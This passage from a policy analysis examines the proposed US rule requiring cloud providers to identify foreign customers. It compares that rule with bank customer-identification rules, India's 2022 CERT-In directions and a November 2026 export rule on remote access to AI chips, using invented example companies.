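Cloud sign-ups are mostly automatic, though, which could help, because software can require a passport for every order above a certain size. This is a reason to tie NIST's levels to the size of the rental, although attackers would learn the thresholds and keep their orders just below them.

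The experiments could overstate or understate how well cloud providers would identify customers, for three reasons. First, most banks and agents never replied to the emails. The researchers believe most of the silent banks don't answer foreign inquiries, but some may have been avoiding a suspicious customer. Cloud providers' sign-up pages are open to everyone, so providers would not get this accidental protection. Second, the email exchanges ended before any account was opened, and a bank that seemed careless in its reply might have asked for more before opening one. Third, the researchers recorded whether firms asked for documents, but did not test whether they would notice false ones.

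The results probably apply best to corporate customers. If a third of the banks that asked for documents were vague about whose they wanted, an ordinary hosting company could easily verify Kestrel Maps' representative without asking who controls Front Range Holdings. An attacker using a shell company would then appear in the provider's records as a respectable American customer.

### Evidence that would settle it

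The most useful missing figure is the share of abusive accounts that were opened without identity verification. Large providers close abusive accounts every day and could sort a sample of them into new accounts with false details, new accounts with verified details, hijacked accounts of honest customers, and resellers' accounts. If most were hijacked, the skeptics would largely be right. If most were new and unverified, identity checks would at least target the main problem.

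That share would have to be weighted by harm, because one server used by an intelligence service may do more damage than thousands that send fraudulent emails. It would also need to be combined with the proportion of attackers whom a check stops and the proportion of those stopped who don't rent elsewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the harm from rented American servers comes from unverified new foreign accounts, identity checks stop 20 percent of that harm, and half of the attackers they stop find a server elsewhere. The rule would then prevent 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 6 percent of the harm. If the harm were $10 billion a year, that would be worth $600 million, more than the Department's high cost estimate but less than the $1.6 billion figure based on a wider count of firms. If only 30 percent of the harm came from unverified accounts and the checks stopped only 10 percent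 of it, the rule would prevent 1.5 percent, or $150 million, which is less than either cost figure.

A provider could measure the middle figure by experiment. It could require passports for new accounts in randomly chosen countries, then compare how many accounts per thousand it later closed for abuse in those countries and in the rest. Choosing individual sign-ups at random would work less well, because an attacker who was asked for a passport could try again until he got the easier form. Researchers who scan the internet for malicious servers, as RiskIQ and Silent Push did, could check whether the abuse reappeared at other hosts.

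The Department could also copy Findley's method. If a group of providers agreed, Department staff could apply for accounts as invented customers of varying risk, some with documents that a careful check should reject, and count how many were approved. That would reveal more about a CIP than the yearly certification form, on which a provider describes its own checks.

Government files probably already contain evidence of whether identifying cloud customers helps investigators. Agencies could count how often a request for a customer's records led them to a person, and compare accounts the provider had verified with accounts it had not. They could also count how often the records arrived too late, and how often they helped find another server or victim despite a false name. If records from verified accounts were rarely more useful, the case for collecting passports would rest almost entirely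 on deterrence.

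## Identification rules already in force for banks, Indian cloud providers and AI data centers

A federal rule has required American banks to identify their customers since 2003, and India has required cloud and virtual-server companies to do so since 2022. In November 2026 the Department began requiring sellers of advanced chips to find out who rents those chips in data centers abroad. These rules settle several questions that the 2024 proposal leaves open, though not always well.

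### What a bank has to collect

Congress ordered the bank rule in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Treasury and the federal bank regulators issued the rule, now 31 CFR 1020.220, in May 2003, and banks had to comply by that October. The Commerce Department took much of its cloud proposal from this text, including the name "customer identification program", the risk-based approach and the requirement of a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity.

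If Lucía Ferreira, the developer in Montevideo, applied for an account at an American bank, the bank would have to obtain her name, date of birth, street address and an identification number before opening it. As a foreigner, she could give the number of her passport or of another government document that has her photograph and shows her nationality or residence. If she had no street address, the bank could accept that of a relative or another contact person. This option would help customers who live where houses have no formal address, but the Department did not include it in its proposal.

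Of the items banks must collect, only the name and address also appear on the proposal's minimum list. The proposal's other items, such as the email address and IP addresses, concern how a customer reaches and pays the provider, whereas the date of birth and identification number that banks collect help distinguish people with the same name.

The bank rule also weakens the Department's argument against identification numbers, which was that checking them would be too burdensome. A bank has to verify only enough of the items it collects to form its reasonable belief. Lakeside Hosting could likewise record a passport number without asking Uruguay whether it is genuine. The number would prove little at sign-up, but investigators could check it later.

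The bank rule gives more guidance on verification methods than the proposal for cloud providers does. For individuals, it lists unexpired government-issued photo identification as an example of acceptable evidence. Other methods it lists include comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau's files and checking references with other financial institutions. A bank's program must also cover customers who never appear in person, as is the case with nearly everyone who rents a server.

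### What a bank has to keep

A bank must keep the four identifying items for five years after the account closes, and its notes on how it verified them for five years after making them. If Yuliia Marchenko opened a bank account in September 2026 and closed it in September 2036, the bank could discard its verification notes in September 2031, while she was still a customer, but would have to keep her name, birth date, address and passport number until September 2041. The proposal requires only two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, but it covers the whole file, including a growing log of IP addresses.

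For passports, the bank rule requires only a description of the document, with its type, number, place of issue and any dates of issue and expiry. The proposal leaves unclear whether Lakeside could delete Yuliia's scans. The Department could settle this by adopting the bank rule's wording.

The bank rule is also clearer about existing customers. A person who already has an account does not count as a new customer if the bank reasonably believes it knows who the person is. A similar clause would spare Lakeside from rechecking foreign customers whose passports it had already seen, but not the many others it knows only by a card and an email address.

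Regulators loosened one part of the rule in 2025. Banks generally had to obtain an American customer's identification number, which is a taxpayer number, from the customer. An order of June 27, which the Federal Reserve joined a few weeks later, lets banks obtain it from another source, such as a credit bureau. The change responds to customers' reluctance to type a full Social Security number into a website. It does little for foreigners, most of whom have no such number, but it shows that regulators accept that a firm can get some identifying information from someone other than the customer.

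### Relying on another firm

A bank may rely on another financial institution to identify its customers if doing so is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises the other institution, and the law requires that institution to run an anti-money-laundering program. Their contract must require the other institution to certify every year that it has its program in place and will perform the checks. If the bank meets these conditions, regulators do not hold it responsible when the other institution performs the checks badly.

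Lakeside would be in a worse position with Thermaic Cloud, its reseller in Thessaloniki, because no American regulator supervises Thermaic and Lakeside could face a penalty for continuing to deal with a reseller that neglected its program. The Department took something very like the annual certification from banking, but without the protection that comes with it.

Thermaic's closest counterpart in banking is a foreign bank that holds an account at an American bank and moves its own clients' money through it. The American bank must investigate the foreign bank, but it does not ordinarily identify that bank's clients. Congress separately lets the Treasury or the Attorney General seek information about those clients by subpoenaing the foreign bank's records, including those it keeps abroad. The foreign bank must name an agent in the United States to receive the subpoena. If it neither complies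 nor contests the subpoena, the government can notify the American bank, which must end the relationship within ten business days.

That would address the main weakness of the reseller duty. The proposal would force Lakeside to drop Thermaic for having no program, but not for refusing to give investigators the file of a client who attacked a hospital. The Department could not copy the bank power, because it rests on a statute written for banks, but it could require providers to put a similar promise in their resale contracts.

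The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also contains a subpart on sharing information about bank customers. One provision lets FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, send a suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions, which must search their accounts and recent transactions and report any match within two weeks. Another lets banks that have notified FinCEN share suspicions of money laundering or terrorism with one another, with protection from lawsuits. The cloud proposal has no equivalent of the search, and it would let providers exchange threat information but without that protection. The proposal also takes the idea of "special measures" from the next subpart, which lets the Treasury impose them on foreign banks and jurisdictions that it considers a serious money-laundering risk.

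### Who owns a bank's corporate customers

The 2003 rule did not generally require banks to identify the owners of companies that opened accounts. FinCEN added that duty in 2016, in section 1010.230, and banks had to comply from May 2018. A bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the company's equity, and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it, such as its chief executive. The bank therefore has to identify at most five people per company.

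For Kestrel Maps, the Delaware company in the earlier example, the bank would name Dana and Omar as owners and Erik as the manager. Suppose Dana then moves her shares into Front Range Holdings and sells most of Front Range to Farid. The proposal doesn't say how to treat such a chain, but FinCEN's 2018 guidance for banks multiplies the stakes, which gives Farid 24 percent. This method is simple but easy to get around, because the bank would record only Omar as an owner and Erik as the manager, even though Farid can decide how 40 percent of Kestrel's shares vote.

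FinCEN's other choices would work better in the cloud rule. It defines the manager much more narrowly than the proposal's undefined "substantial control". Banks need not identify the owners of companies listed on the main American stock exchanges, and for a nonprofit corporation they identify only the manager. If the Department adopted these exceptions, a large listed American company would no longer come under the cloud rule just because its chief executive lives in London.

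The bank may accept the company's list of owners as complete unless it knows of something that casts doubt on it. The bank does verify that the people listed are who they claim to be. If Kestrel's representative left Farid off the list, even a careful check of Omar's passport would not reveal Farid. This may partly explain why banks in Findley's experiments were so vague about whose documents they wanted.

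The government has since relaxed the rules on identifying companies' owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, would have required most American companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. In February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account, unless something has cast doubt on the earlier information. A cloud provider could not easily ask more of Kestrel than Kestrel's bank does, and it would have no federal register of American companies' owners to check the answers against.

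### India's directions of 2022

CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued its directions on April 28, 2022, under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. Most of them concern security incidents, which companies must report within six hours of noticing them. One applies to data centers and to providers of cloud services, virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay a customer's traffic and hide where it comes from. These companies must register:

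- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers;
- the dates of the rental;
- the IP addresses allotted to the customer or in use;
- the email address, IP address and time of sign-up;
- the purpose of the rental;
- the customer's "ownership pattern".

Providers must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves, and system logs for a rolling 180 days. CERT-In's FAQ extends these duties to companies that serve users in India without an office there, and exempts VPNs that employers run for their own staff.

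The Indian list is the closest existing match to the Department's. Lakeside would already hold most of the information on it under the proposed rule. The main addition is the purpose of the rental. Lakeside would learn little from this about a $5 server, since an attacker would write "website". If a customer ordered forty dedicated machines, however, Lakeside could compare the stated purpose with how the machines were used.

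The directions cover every customer, Indian or foreign, so a provider never has to establish anyone's citizenship, which is one of the hardest problems in the proposal. They are otherwise vaguer than the proposal. They do not define "validated", set a standard such as reasonable belief, or explain what to do with a customer who fails the check. CERT-In's answers describe an ownership pattern as basic information, such as whether the customer is an individual or a company and who manages it. An Indian provider could collect that information without learning about Farid.

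The directions also set no separate duties for resellers. A reseller that rents servers to the public in India appears to count as a provider, so it would have to register its own customers. CERT-In could pursue the reseller directly if it could reach it.

### The companies that withdrew

CERT-In set the directions to take effect 60 days after it issued them, but later gave small businesses until September 25, 2022 to comply and gave all providers the same extension for validating customer details. Several VPN companies withdrew their servers from India before the deadlines. ExpressVPN announced its withdrawal in early June, Surfshark and NordVPN followed that month, and Proton VPN did so in September. All of them advertise that they keep no records of user activity, so they could hardly comply without changing what they sell.

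VPN companies that removed their servers from India kept serving Indians, and little changed for customers who wanted anonymity. ExpressVPN, for example, used machines in Singapore and the United Kingdom to give customers Indian IP addresses. Indian police could have seized or inspected a server in Mumbai, but now they have to ask another country for help.

The general cloud companies stayed in India. AWS opened a second group of data centers there, in Hyderabad, in November 2022. This is some evidence against the prediction that identity rules would drive cloud business away, but it is limited because such sites take years to build and India is too large a market to leave over these rules. A small hosting company with a few Indian customers could decide differently.

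The VPN withdrawals from India are probably the better guide to how the American proposal would affect VPN companies. The Department counts proxy services as IaaS, and a VPN company does much the same work. A foreign VPN company that rents servers from Lakeside to relay its users' traffic could therefore be a foreign reseller, and Lakeside would have to make it identify those users or stop serving it. Companies that left India over the same demand would presumably give up their American servers too, or find a host that is not a US provider. The withdrawals seem to strengthen the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's warning about people under repressive governments who depend on such tools.

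Little is public about enforcement. A company that fails to comply can be fined, and the person responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year. Parliament raised the maximum fine a hundredfold in 2023, to 10 million rupees. SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in September 2022. There is no known final judgment in the case, and no known prosecution of a cloud provider over its customer records. Around the start of 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores, including one from Cloudflare, after orders from the Indian government. Press reports linked the removals to the 2022 directions, but the government did not publicly explain them.

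CERT-In has not published figures on whether attackers now rent fewer Indian servers or whether the records have helped identify anyone. After four years of a rule close to the Department's, there is therefore good evidence about who leaves but almost none about whether identification works.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the cloud proposal, also controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy these chips but could apparently rent them in data centers outside China. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

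In its press release, BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip controls through data centers in third countries. The interim final rule binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

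The new section 744.24 requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, when the supplier knows they are going to a data center that provides, or is about to provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies from listed countries. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The listed countries are Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

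Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centers, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to reach the 12 million threshold. It takes 223 of Nvidia's more powerful B300s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Anything Lucía or Thermaic's hotels might rent would be far below the threshold.

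Suppose Tagus Compute, an invented data center company in Lisbon, wants to buy 1,000 H100s from an American server maker. It plans to rent 500 to a Dublin software company owned by a group in Hangzhou, and 300 to a company in Beijing. The Dublin company counts as a listed-country customer because its ultimate parent is Chinese. Neither customer alone would rent the 758 H100s needed to reach the threshold, but the threshold appears to apply to all listed-country customers together. Their 800 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, so the server maker needs a license if it knows of the plan. Moving 400 of the chips to Porto and connecting the two sites would not change this, because the rule adds up "linked data centers", including those with only a digital link.

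### Looking through the data center

To show that it lacks knowledge, the server maker must meet BIS's expectation that it obtain information about the checks Tagus makes on its customers and be able to hand that information over. It therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The checks must cover whether a customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled from a listed country.

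The checks cover more than the license trigger does. If a Chinese investor owned 30 percent of one of Tagus's French customers, the checks would have to reveal that, but the customer's chips would count toward the 12 million only if it had a Chinese ultimate parent or headquarters. The extra information makes it harder for a Chinese group to hide behind a restructured subsidiary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the trigger in the broader terms, so exporters may want BIS to confirm which reading is right.

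If Tagus refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS treats this as a "red flag" (a warning sign) and presumes that the server maker has the knowledge that triggers the license requirement. The server maker must resolve the doubt before shipping, so in practice it would get the answers, apply for a license or lose the sale. The presumption applies even if Tagus has an honest reason for not answering, such as a confidentiality clause or European data protection law.

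The 2024 proposal puts much less pressure on an intermediary that withholds client information. Thermaic would have to show Lakeside its procedures, but it could decline to reveal anything about a particular client, and the proposal would not require Lakeside to presume the worst. Such a presumption suits a rare purchase worth millions of dollars. Applying it to Thermaic's 400 clients, who each pay a few dollars a month, would probably end the business. A final cloud rule could limit the presumption to resellers that rent out large clusters or that a provider has already received complaints about.

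The chip rule also covers access through further intermediaries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it as covering computing power that an intermediary supplies to or for a listed-country company. If Tagus rented its chips to a Spanish reseller that served the Beijing company, the chips would still count. It is unclear whether the duties in the 2024 proposal extend to a reseller's own resellers.

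When the server maker ships without a license, it must warn Tagus that a later change to the restricted use would need BIS's permission, and tell Tagus to follow BIS's "know your customer" guidance. The first step in that guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, is to look for red flags. If Tagus starts with European customers and takes on the Beijing company a year later, Tagus must obtain the license. Data centers that already served listed-country customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.

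BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made know-your-customer screening of remote users a condition of favorable treatment for certain chip exports. The November rule extends the idea to data centers in general, whether or not their chips would otherwise need a license.

### Data centers inside the United States

The rule does not cover chip deliveries within the United States. Although it applies to "any destination worldwide", it regulates only exports, reexports and transfers within a country. The export regulations define such a transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country, and a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. A server maker in Texas that delivers chips to a data center in Virginia does none of these things.

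The rest of the rule supports this reading. The note on diligence refers to the "foreign data center", and the preamble refers to data centers outside the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the control as applying to operators at non-US data centers. The rule is less clear about linked sites. If Tagus connected its Lisbon chips to a cluster in Virginia, the American capacity might count toward the 12 million when Tagus bought more chips for Lisbon. BIS should settle that question after the comment period.

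The Beijing company could therefore rent 800 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, although sanctions and other controls might still prevent the deal. At present, the US government controls rented chips more tightly in Lisbon than in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would matter most for rentals like this one, because it applies to US providers and would require the Virginia company to identify the customer and its owners, though it would not forbid the rental. If the customer planned to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks, the provider would also have to report that to the Department, but Trump has revoked the executive order behind that part of the proposal.

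The November rule also has legal problems. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "remote access" and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new power from Congress to regulate such services. BIS nevertheless based the rule on its existing export-control statute. It also now maintains that its 2023 restrictions already covered some remote access, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. These doubts do not carry over to the cloud proposal, which rests on IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, but a court that read one of the Bureau's statutes narrowly might be less willing to read another broadly.

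### The four sets of rules side by side

The Department's two-year period is the shortest of the four, but each period runs from a different event. Only the proposal would require every firm to describe its identification program to the government each year. Bank examiners inspect programs instead, which means more work for the government and less paperwork for the bank. The entries for the chip rule concern section 744.24, except for the monthly reports, which come from a separate provision on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Under that provision, shipments to recipients with American headquarters or an American parent need no license, but suppliers report them.

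| | 2024 proposal | US bank rules | India's directions | Chip rule of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must check | US IaaS providers, and their foreign resellers by contract | Banks | Data centers and providers of cloud services, virtual servers and VPNs | Suppliers of advanced chips, and the foreign data centers that use them |
| Whom they check | Foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, after separating them from Americans | New customers, American or foreign, and the owners and one manager of most companies | All customers | The data center's customers, and whoever owns or controls them |
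| What they collect | Name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number, IP addresses | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Validated name, address and telephone number; email and IP addresses; dates and purpose of rental; ownership pattern | Information on the data center's own checks, including any ownership or control from listed countries |
| How long they keep it | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it | Identifying details: five years after the account closes. Verification notes: five years after the bank makes them | At least five years after the customer leaves | Generally five years after the transaction ends, under the ordinary export rules |
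| How they treat intermediaries | A foreign reseller must run its own CIP or lose its account | A bank may rely on another federally regulated institution, and generally does not identify a foreign bank's clients | No separate duties; a reseller that serves the public appears to be a provider itself | Suppliers look through the data center to its customers, and access through an intermediary counts |
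| What the government receives | A yearly certification, the CIP on request, and reports on AI training | Reports of suspicious transactions, answers to searches for named suspects, and access during inspections | Customer details when CERT-In orders them, and incident reports within six hours | License applications, diligence records on request, and monthly reports on some shipments |
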